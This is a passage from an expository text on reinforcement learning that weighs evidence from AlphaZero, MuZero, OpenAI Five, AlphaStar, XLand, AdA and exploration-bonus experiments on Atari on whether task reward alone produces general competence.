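The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third, scaled by a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large network weights. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search found that the move wins a piece and spent 70% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

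The search contributes a great deal to playing strength as well as to learning. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the large network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, which made it slightly weaker than the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games. Silver and colleagues reported 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

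### Exploration without a bonus

AlphaZero's reward included no bonus for novelty, but its search favoured moves it had tried less often. The second term in the selection formula shrinks each time a simulation tries a move, much like the bonus for untried exits in the maze. A supporter of curiosity could fairly call this a built-in drive to explore. Unlike an intrinsic bonus, it affects which continuations the program examines and never enters the return. The program can examine a bad move in one simulation without risking the game by playing it.

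The search can still ignore moves to which the network gives a very low probability. Suppose $c=1$ and the leading move keeps a score of about 0.4. A move that no simulation has tried has $Q=0$ and $N=0$, so after $n$ simulations it scores $P\sqrt{n}$. If the network gives it a probability of 5%, it overtakes the leader after 64 simulations. If the network gives it 1%, it needs 1,600 simulations, but the search stops at 800. The search would therefore never try a strong move that the network wrongly rated at 1%, and training would never correct the error.

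AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero avoid this by adding random noise at the root, the position from which the search starts:

$$P(s,a)=(1-\epsilon)\,p_a+\epsilon\,\eta_a,\qquad \epsilon=0.25$$

The numbers $\eta_a$ are random proportions that add up to 1, and in Go a few moves usually receive most of the total. If the neglected move receives $\eta_a=0.2$, its probability rises from 1% to 5.75% and the search tries it after about 50 simulations. If the move is bad, the search then visits it less often. Silver and colleagues also varied the training games by having AlphaGo Zero choose the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to the visit counts, instead of always taking the most visited move.

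The improving opponent also adds variety by creating positions that weaker play would never have reached. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and claiming territory. It didn't always learn skills in the same order as humans. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only much later in training.

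### Why board games are generous with feedback

Two players who move at random still finish a game of Go. AlphaGo Zero's games ended after at most 722 moves and were then scored to determine the winner. Since one side's loss is the other's win, every decisive game gave the network an example of success, starting with the first. The untrained agent in the ten-junction maze, by contrast, fails about a thousand times before its first reward.

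Draws weaken the signal, though less than one might expect. Suppose nine in ten early chess games are drawn and each side wins half of the rest. Each result then carries about 0.57 bits on average, roughly fifty times as much as a pass/fail reward with a success rate of one in a thousand.

Search adds a second kind of feedback. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and for each move AlphaZero stores a set of search probabilities as a training target. These targets come from computation, so they are not 150 independent observations of the world. Early in training, the useful information in them probably comes mostly from positions near the end of the game, where simulations reach real results. But because every move has its own target, the learner doesn't have to work out which of its 150 moves deserve credit for a single win.

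An experiment with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, suggests that this matters. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced its search-based training with ordinary value learning in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with the same network size and amount of training. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. (Atari games with rare rewards are a harder test of exploration, and the section on intrinsic bonuses covers them.)

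AlphaZero trained against an evenly matched opponent, itself, and played tens of millions of games in a perfect simulator. Most tasks outside games have no such opponent, and most cannot be simulated this way. AlphaZero's success is good evidence that reward can be informative enough under its training conditions, but weak evidence that it would be without them.

### The rules, and one network per game

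AlphaZero used the rules to determine which moves were legal, what each imagined move would do and when the game was over. Roitblat counts this among the knowledge that designers supply but don't credit. MuZero addresses part of this objection. It converts the position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns a function that predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from the current hidden state and a proposed move. A second function returns move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The hidden state is trained only to give accurate predictions of reward, value and the search's choices, not to reproduce the board.

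MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it had a smaller network. Its learned model also continued to work in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero had no rules to plan with, but Schrittwieser and colleagues told it which moves were legal in the actual position, and it practised in an environment that enforced the rules and scored the games.

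An AlphaZero network trained for one game cannot be used for another, because its inputs and outputs are specific to that game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, makes the weaker point that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The chess network takes an 8×8 board with 119 layers of features and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes a 19×19 board with 17 layers and chooses among 362. People have to design these inputs and outputs before training starts. The training method itself covers only two-player games with full information and a definite result. MuZero extended that range to 57 Atari games, but this did not test whether skill at one game carries over to another.

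### Shaped reward in Dota 2

Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, also ends with a winner. But a game takes about 20,000 decisions, and each side sees only part of the map. OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play it without tree search. If the only reward had been the win or loss at the end, the program would have had to learn all those decisions from one result per game.

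Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a shaped reward. They added credit for events such as collecting resources and signals for characters dying, which they chose using their own knowledge of the game. They also subtracted the other team's reward, so a team gained only by doing better than its opponents. They reported that the additional signals were important for successful training.

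OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Its training would have taken a machine performing $10^{15}$ operations a second about 770 days. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

OpenAI then opened the program to the public to see whether creative play could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Excluding the abandoned games, it won about 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

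The matches used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes. Handwritten scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The engineers modified the network, its inputs or the training process more than twenty times over ten months, carrying over the learned weights each time. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they set many details without full ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). The run shows that ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward can master a very long game, but not that rewarding only the match result would have been enough.

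### Human games in StarCraft II

AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes discovering new strategies by ordinary self-play as intractable. The paper's example is a player that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse than before, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct actions that would make aircraft useful. In Glukhov's argument, half-built block codes presented the same obstacle.

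AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained model. Some agents also received extra reward for following a build order, or another summary of a strategy, taken from a human game. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of players on the official server, and the final agents ranked above 99.8%.

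Vinyals and colleagues tested the contribution of human data in a simplified setting, with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

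A program that never acts scores zero on this scale, and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. The agent without human data had therefore learned almost nothing useful. Starting from human play was also not enough by itself, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Keeping the agent close to human play as it learned produced a larger gain of 380 points.

This is strong evidence that match results alone were insufficient in that setting and with that amount of training. The table can't show whether the agent needed human knowledge specifically, because it includes no agent with a curiosity bonus or a shaped reward of the kind OpenAI used in Dota 2. Either might have helped an agent that started from random weights. A much longer run might have helped too, though there is little reason to expect it when the agent scored below the easiest built-in opponent.

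The choice of opponents also mattered. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, so pure self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of agents, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in others. Adding these exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the simplified setting. A single, continually updated opponent was enough for AlphaZero in chess and Go, at least as measured by matches against strong programs.

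### The four conditions applied

None of the six systems meets all four conditions of a clean test.

| System | Random weights | Task reward only | Curriculum or other help | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No, human games first | Yes, in its reinforcement learning stage | Rules, handcrafted features, self-play | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | Rules, board symmetry, self-play | No |
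| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Rules, self-play | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Legal moves in the actual position, self-play | No |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | No, shaped reward | Scripted choices, randomised games, self-play | No |
| AlphaStar | No, human games first | No, added reward for human strategies | League of opponents, penalty for leaving human play | No |

AlphaZero and MuZero come closest to showing that task reward alone is enough, and they are strong evidence against the claim that complex skill always requires curiosity or human examples. In the two video games, however, the developers had good computing resources and matches with a clear winner, and still found it necessary to train on more than the match result. Plausible reasons are that the video games are longer, hide information from players, and were played without search. The board games differ in all three ways, so the comparison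 can't show which of them mattered.

The entries in the last column depend on what counts as a task. Stooke and colleagues define a task to include the other players' policies. By that definition, playing Stockfish was a held-out task for AlphaZero, which beat it without having trained against it. But Stockfish plays good chess, and a program trained against good players has already practiced many of the positions that good play produces.

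### Losing to bad play

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. Its main attack leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones. KataGo then fails to defend the ring, and the adversary captures it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

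KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the training data. This helped but didn't fix the problem, as KataGo still lost more than half its games to retrained adversaries using a known type of attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a December 2023 version against a retrained adversary, which won 65% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. After the developer added positions from this adversary too, another retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 simulations per move. The paper interprets the lower win rates as a sign that the defence makes attacks harder and may narrow their range.

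Self-play is a likely explanation. KataGo learned mostly from games between copies of itself, which probably seldom built and attacked such rings. Its value estimates could therefore be badly wrong in these positions without making it lose many training games. Extra search helps little if the network misjudges the positions where the search stops. KataGo is superhuman in games like those it trained on or meets in ordinary competition, but it may be far weaker elsewhere.

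It is reasonable to object that the 97% figure comes from an unfair test, because the adversary had a fixed victim to practise against, and a human champion might also have weaknesses that such an opponent could find. But this objection doesn't explain why people could use the same trick, or why it still worked after the victim was retrained.

A defender of the "Reward is enough" conjecture could respond that KataGo needed more varied opponents, since the conjecture concerns rich environments and copies of one player are not a very rich one. AlphaStar's exploiters partly support this. But later attacks on KataGo suggest that adding known failures to the training data is a slow way to supply that variety. The attacks don't show whether human games would have worked better, because the experiments did not compare programs that differed only in whether they trained on human games.

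## Agents tested on games they never trained on

KataGo's losses show how narrow a superhuman program can be when it has trained mostly against itself. DeepMind's XLand project instead trained one agent on about 700,000 games and tested it on others. Its 2023 successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), could also apply what it learned in one attempt at a task to the next. Both agents started from random weights and trained without text or human demonstrations, so they provide some of the most direct large-scale evidence on whether reward can produce general competence.

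### Worlds, goals and other players

An XLand world is a small landscape of floors at different heights, joined by ramps and scattered with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Software generates the landscape and places the objects. Up to three players move around the world. Each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds. The agent receives a small image from its viewpoint and a description of its own goal, but not of the other players' goals. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

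Goals use four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to the objects, players and floors, they give 212 basic statements, such as "the agent is holding the purple sphere", each of which is true or false at any moment. A goal consists of one or more options, and an option is a list of statements that must all be true together. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, then Stooke and colleagues define the reward as

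$$r_{\mathbf{g}}(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum is 1 only if every statement in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied.

One of the paper's example goals can be met in two ways. The agent must hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, with an empty-handed opponent in view. The first option gives $\min(0,1)=0$ and the second gives $\min(1,1,1)=1$, so the reward is 1. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, the second option becomes $\min(1,1,0)=0$ and the reward falls to 0. The agent can restore the reward by fetching the purple sphere and staying close to the opponent, who now holds the yellow one. If the goal is satisfied for 400 of the 900 steps, the undiscounted return is 400.

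The same goal can be trivial or very hard, depending on the world and on what the other players do. Hide and Seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that three options of three statements each allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games, assuming that each statement can be made true independently of the others. The goals of these games are logically different, but many call for much the same behaviour, such as walking up to a purple cube or walking up to a yellow one.

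### How the XLand agent trained

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to increase expected return on the current training tasks. In addition to this reward, the network received a supervised signal. It learned to predict which statements in its goal were true, using the simulator's record of the correct answers. Stooke and colleagues also built the logic of the goals into the network. Its goal-attention module estimates a value for each option in the goal separately and switches to an option if it has a higher estimated value than the whole goal.

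Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. So before the agent trained on a task, it and a policy that acted at random each played the task ten times. The task passed the filter only if the random policy did badly and the agent reliably beat it but rarely scored very high. The thresholds could, for example, exclude any task on which random play earned at least 5 of the possible 900 points, or on which the agent exceeded 450 in any of its ten attempts. The filter keeps the result of an episode informative, as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

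Thresholds that suit a beginner can hold back a stronger agent. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained a population of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate, and compared them periodically on validation tasks. When one agent clearly outperformed another, its weights and settings replaced the weaker agent's, with small random changes to the settings.

The best agent of each population became a teacher for the next generation. For their first 4 billion steps, the new agents learned from both reward and the teacher's action probabilities, a technique called distillation. The teacher also joined the pool of other players. There were five generations.

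The curriculum began before the first generation. Many of the worlds came from an earlier run in which a separate agent learned to find an object. Software kept a new world only if that agent succeeded in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts.

### Self reward-play

The first two generations did not train on the task reward. They used an objective that Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play, which rewards the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again:

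$$r_t^{\text{srp}}=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

The discount drops to zero at every change, so the agent benefits from reaching the next change quickly but gets no credit for later changes. An agent that reaches the purple sphere and stays there collects task reward at every step, but it gets no more self reward-play reward until it leaves.

The XLand agent was given this odd objective because it could not observe its reward. Under task reward, an agent that moved objects risked changing its reward from 1 to 0 without knowing it. According to Stooke and colleagues, this discouraged interaction with the world. Self reward-play makes a change in either direction worthwhile.

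Self reward-play resembles an intrinsic drive because it encourages exploration and rewards undoing the goal, which the task does not reward. But it is computed from the task's reward, whereas an intrinsic bonus doesn't depend on task success. It also doesn't reward novelty, since the agent could earn it by walking towards and away from the same sphere for the whole episode. It is probably best described as an altered task reward. XLand is therefore not an example of competence from task reward alone, but it also doesn't show that agents need curiosity.

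The results before and after the switch to task reward suggest what each objective contributed:

| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least some reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Stooke and colleagues measured scores against the best mixture of agents they had previously trained on the same goal, so a score of 112% means better than those agents, not better than perfect play. After two generations of self reward-play, the agent could earn some reward on almost every task but was often poor at continuing to earn it. Most of the later improvement was in how well it did the tasks.

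### What happened without the extra machinery

Stooke and colleagues also trained agents from random weights with parts of the method removed. The full early-generation method earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. That share fell significantly as they removed the task filter, the zero discount and self reward-play in turn. An agent trained with none of these learned no meaningful policy. They conclude that pure reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks does not succeed in XLand.

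That failed run nearly meets the four conditions of a clean test. It is a significant negative result, especially since the environment was much more varied than a board game. But it used one learning algorithm and limited training, and the agent could not observe its reward. A defender of the "Reward is enough" conjecture could reasonably blame any of these for the failure.

In a separate experiment modelled on the third generation, the task filter mattered most. Removing only this filter reduced the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Removing the population reduced the best agent's score by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. These agents trained on task reward, but each had first imitated a teacher trained with self reward-play, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would have worked without that imitation.

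Starting a new generation also worked better than continuing an old one. When Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, the fifth overtook it, even though both had the same amount of training after the split.

### Capture the Flag, Hide and Seek, and the failures

The test set contained 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward on all but a few per cent of them. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were tasks people could not solve either, such as making an uncooperative opponent hold an object. The agent's breadth is impressive, but the standard of success is low, because a single step of reward is enough to count.

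Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek. The agent earned reward in both of these games, and its average return across all 42 tasks was 585. No agent can score more than 900, so it achieved at least 65% of the best possible result.

In Capture the Flag, a player must bring the opponent's cube back to its base while its own cube is also there. The fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way back, which the fifth-generation agent usually managed. In hide and seek, the fifth-generation agent hid by running up a ramp and keeping to the opposite side of a platform from the seeker. As a seeker, it followed its opponent closely, whereas its predecessor stopped as soon as it had the opponent in view.

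To examine Hide and Seek in more detail, Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the final agent during training, one every 10 billion steps. They played every snapshot against every other and against itself, 169 pairings in all, on 1,000 worlds each. Later snapshots did better in both roles, although they had never trained against one another. They had, however, trained on games in which their own goal was to see the other player, while that player pursued some other goal. The agent's opponents were also other programs, so these results say little about how it would fare against people. (OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which the next section compares with curiosity-trained agents, trained on the game itself.)

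The agent failed completely on six of the 42 hand-made tasks. In one, it had to cross a chasm but fell in and could not get out, and its training worlds had no inescapable regions. In another, it had to lead another player, which was programmed to follow it, to a particular floor. To succeed, it needed to try different movements and observe how the other player responded, but it did not do this.

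The agent did better in a world where it had to reach an upper floor without a ramp, a situation that training could not produce. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. It failed tasks that required several ramps. Stooke and colleagues' claim that the agent scores in every evaluation level a human can solve holds for the generated test set, but not for the hand-made tasks. At least one of the six tasks it failed was solvable, since the agent learned to lead its follower after a little more training.

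That extra training, or fine-tuning, consisted of 100 million steps on the task in question. It took about 30 minutes of computing, though it amounts to five months of play in the simulated world. On a selection of hand-made tasks, it raised the agent's reward from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. A network with random weights reached only 9% after the same 100 million steps, and on most of these tasks it earned nothing. (Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340%, probably because tasks with very low initial scores produce huge percentage gains.)

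Earlier training on reward can therefore make success on a new task likely enough for reward to be useful, a role that other researchers assign to pretraining on data. This comparison doesn't count the billions of steps that the general agent had already taken. It also doesn't include an agent pretrained to predict its observations, so it can't show which kind of preparation is better.

### AdA and memory across trials

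AdA trained in an extended environment, XLand 2.0, with rules for how objects combine. Under one rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent may be told only part of a rule, or only that a rule exists. If its goal is to hold a purple cube, it must find out by experiment which objects to bring together, and a wrong combination can destroy something it needs.

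Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets. During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task. Its memory persisted from trial to trial and was cleared before the next task. In testing, its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between trials had to come from memory. Training an agent across many tasks so that it can learn new ones in this way is called meta-reinforcement learning.

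AdA uses a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, as its memory of recent observations and actions. Unlike the original XLand agent, it also receives its previous reward as an input, which indicates whether an experiment has worked.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested its agent, AdA, on 1,000 generated tasks outside the training set. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. On its first trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not hurt its first attempts. In a hand-made task where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, AdA tried different combinations until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version fine-tuned for that task.

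The team also gave 30 hand-made tasks to human players. The median score rose over successive trials for both AdA and people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because the controls were difficult. Human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

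"Human timescale" describes how quickly AdA adapts after training, not how long the training took. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at the simulator's rate of 7.5 observations per second. The human players also had prior experience, from a lifetime of handling physical objects. The comparison is good evidence that training on reward can produce fast learning, but it doesn't measure how efficient that training is.

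### Scale, curriculum and reward in AdA

The Adaptive Agents Team tested two automatic methods of choosing AdA's training tasks, and both strongly outperformed random sampling. The simpler one resembled XLand's task filter and compared the agent with a policy that does nothing. The other kept an archive of tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. The archive was better at producing agents that kept improving over many trials.

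Performance also increased with scale. The team tested Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters and memories of 600 to 4,200 time steps. Larger networks and longer memories produced higher scores, particularly when the agent had several trials and on the tasks where it did worst. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, especially for the larger of the two networks tested. However, the largest network was not always the best choice for a fixed computing budget. The team ran each comparison with a single random seed because it had seen little variation between seeds.

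Distillation helped even when it added no experience. The team trained a teacher for 25 billion steps, then trained an identical student network that began by imitating the teacher. The student scored much higher than a teacher that kept training, even with the first teacher's experience included in the student's total. So when a network fails to learn from reward, the cause may be the difficulty of training networks rather than a lack of information in the reward.

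AdA is better evidence than the original XLand agent that task reward is enough in one respect, because its team did not use shaping rewards in earlier generations, including for its teacher. This general approach can therefore work without altering the reward. But the learning algorithm, network and tasks had also changed, and AdA could observe its reward, so comparing the two projects doesn't isolate the effect of dropping self reward-play. AdA still used an automatic curriculum.

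That curriculum may also include something like curiosity. The team considered several ways to estimate regret, including errors in the agent's internal model. Curiosity bonuses often use prediction errors too, but they reward the agent for seeking them out. For AdA, such errors would affect only which tasks it practises. A supporter of curiosity could argue that the training program now supplies the curiosity instead of the agent, while a defender of task reward could answer that AdA is still rewarded only for success within each task.

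### When gathering information earns reward

AdA's experiments with objects look like curiosity, yet it received no bonus for them. A simple game shows how this can happen. A prize lies behind one of five doors and stays there for ten trials. The agent opens one door per trial and gets a reward of 1 if it finds the prize. An agent without memory succeeds one time in five, for an average total of 2. An agent with memory can try a new door each time until it finds the prize and then keep returning to it. It finds the prize on the third trial on average, so its average total is

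$$\frac{10+9+8+7+6}{5}=8.$$

Training on task reward across many games favours agents that search systematically if the prize is behind a different door in each game but stays there across trials. The advantage disappears if there is only one trial or if the prize moves at random after every trial, because the agent can't use what it learns in one trial to find the prize in the next. It also disappears if the prize is behind the same door in every game, since the agent can learn which door to open.

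*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests the conditions under which agents trained only to collect reward still learn to explore. Two conditions it finds critical are recurring structure in the environment and memory in the agent. The game has both, as does AdA's training.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a small, earlier example in which an agent learned the best strategy for one family of bandits (sets of levers with unknown payoffs) whose payoffs were related. The agent made one exploratory choice that earned nothing and then switched entirely to exploitation, whereas a bonus for novelty would not have taught it when to stop exploring.

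Learning to explore is harder when exploring means giving up a sure reward. If the game had a sixth door that always gave a reward of 0.5, choosing it every time would earn 5, less than the 8 from searching properly. But early in training, before the agent has learned to return to the prize, the other doors give it only 0.2 per trial on average. Training on reward then shifts it towards the safe door, and once it always goes there, it has no chance to learn how to use what a search would reveal.

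Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that agents trained on cumulative reward with leading meta-reinforcement learning methods got stuck not exploring when exploring meant giving up early reward. Norman's solution was to train separate policies for exploring and exploiting. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) argues that training both together on reward can find the best strategy in principle, but that the optimisation is difficult. AdA could probably learn to explore more easily than Norman's agents, because an agent that doesn't know the solution to a sparse-reward task earns almost nothing and so gives up little by experimenting.

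The origins of such behaviour can be hard to trace, as with the original XLand agent. In one hand-made task, it had to place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for nearly a minute until it found a layout that worked, then stopped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this kind of experimentation is a general fallback that emerged from training. They may well be right, but the agent also descended through distillation from agents trained with self reward-play, which rewarded them for changing things.

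Learned exploration is strong evidence against the claim that an agent needs a built-in drive to investigate its surroundings, but it does less to explain how an agent finds its first reward. An agent can learn that searching leads to reward only after some of its searches have done so. Until then, it has to rely on chance, a bonus for exploring or a helpful curriculum. AdA's training curriculum selected tasks that were not too hard for the agent.

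### How new the held-out tasks were

To keep test tasks out of training, Stooke and colleagues used software that rejected any training world that matched a test world and any training game that matched a test game, even if the games' colours were consistently swapped. But a game that differed from a test game by a single statement could still be in the training set. The designers also wanted a "smooth" space of games, in which a small change to a goal makes only a small change to properties such as competitiveness. This helps an agent learn, but it also makes it likely that a held-out game closely resembles some training games. AdA's 1,000 generated test tasks likewise came from the same distribution as its training tasks.

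The hand-made tasks were a harder test. Besides building a ramp, the XLand agent coped with a change of goal partway through an episode, which it had never encountered in training. Stooke and colleagues tested this on 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they also cleared its memory when the goal changed, so the old goal did not seem to interfere with the new one.

Both agents had more trouble when a task departed from a pattern in their training tasks. In training, the XLand agent could always climb out of wherever it fell, and AdA very rarely needed to push one object with another. Billions more tasks with the same patterns would probably not have fixed these failures, but a few thousand with deep pits or useful tools might have. So the size of a task space is a poor guide to how general an agent trained in it will be.

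A defender of "Reward is enough" can take this as support, since agents became more capable as their environment became richer and failed where it was poor. An opponent can reply that people had to invent the relations, rules and filters that made it rich. Roitblat raised the same objection to AlphaZero, but it has somewhat less force here because XLand's designers did not design each game or know in advance how to win it.

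The same approach can be tried in other simulators. *Kinetix* (2024), for example, investigates how to train general agents on an open-ended set of physics-based control tasks. Such work can show whether the method depends on XLand's design, but it is weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of task, because training and testing again share a simulator. A test of that transfer should come from designers who had no part in the training environment. ARC-AGI-3, a later set of unfamiliar games, is closer to such a test.

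## Experiments with and without intrinsic bonuses

AdA's curriculum chose tasks on which the agent had some chance of success. Many tasks have no such curriculum, and researchers came to study learning without one mainly on a handful of Atari games. They trained the same or a similar learner on a game with and without an intrinsic bonus, which directly tests whether curiosity is needed. The Atari scores below date from 2018 to 2023 and are no longer records, but the comparisons are still informative.

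### Montezuma's Revenge without a bonus

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of deadly obstacles and collects keys, gems and other objects. Rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. The first is for a key in the opening room, and an agent that presses buttons at random usually dies before reaching it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) estimates that such an agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

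That is rare but not hopeless. Burda and colleagues' main runs lasted about 490 million steps, long enough for even a random agent to find the key more than a thousand times. Learners without a bonus therefore tend to collect some points and then get stuck:

| Learner without a novelty bonus | Score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| MuZero | 0 |
| Rainbow | 780 |
| Dreamer | 1,852 |
| R2D2 | 2,061 |
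| PPO | 2,497 |
| Ape-X | 2,500 |
| *Average human* | *4,753* |

The MuZero, R2D2 and Ape-X scores come from Schrittwieser and colleagues, the PPO score from Burda and colleagues, and the Dreamer score from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The Rainbow score comes from a study of bonuses, discussed below. Training time and test conditions differed, so small gaps in the table mean little.

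MuZero's score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge is the most striking result, because the same method equalled or beat AlphaZero at board games. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT, a standard form of tree search that involves no learning, also scores 0 because the game has too many states to search. In Go, a search eventually reaches wins and losses, but in Montezuma's Revenge nearly every continuation it could examine ends without reward.

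### Counts, pseudo-counts and random networks

The simplest novelty bonus is $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This fails on raw Atari screens because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so almost every state counts as new.

Pseudo-counts get around the problem with a density model, which estimates how likely a given screen is. Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives to a screen, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after training on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

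$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho},$$

and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. If one more look doubles the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the screen was unfamiliar. Its pseudo-count is about 1, and so is the bonus. If the probability only rises to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is 0.1.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, needs no density model. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network $\hat f_\theta$ learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits, and its squared error is the bonus:

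$$r^{\text{bonus}}(s)=\lVert \hat f_\theta(s)-f(s)\rVert^2$$

Suppose $f$ turns a new screen into $(0.3, -0.7)$ and the second network predicts $(0.1, -0.1)$. The bonus is the squared error, $0.04+0.36=0.40$. After training on similar screens, the prediction might be $(0.28, -0.66)$, and the bonus falls to 0.002. The numbers don't need to mean anything in the game, because the error only measures how familiar the screen is.

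RND has the agent predict a random network's output instead of what happens next, because some events remain unpredictable however often the agent sees them. An agent that earns a bonus for errors in predicting what happens next could watch television static indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The random network never changes and its output depends only on the current screen, so in principle the agent's error can always shrink.

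### What random network distillation gained

Burda and colleagues tested three versions of the same learner on six games with rare rewards. The baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without a bonus. The second version added a bonus from random network distillation (RND), and the third added a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | RND | Next-screen error | Average human |
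|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

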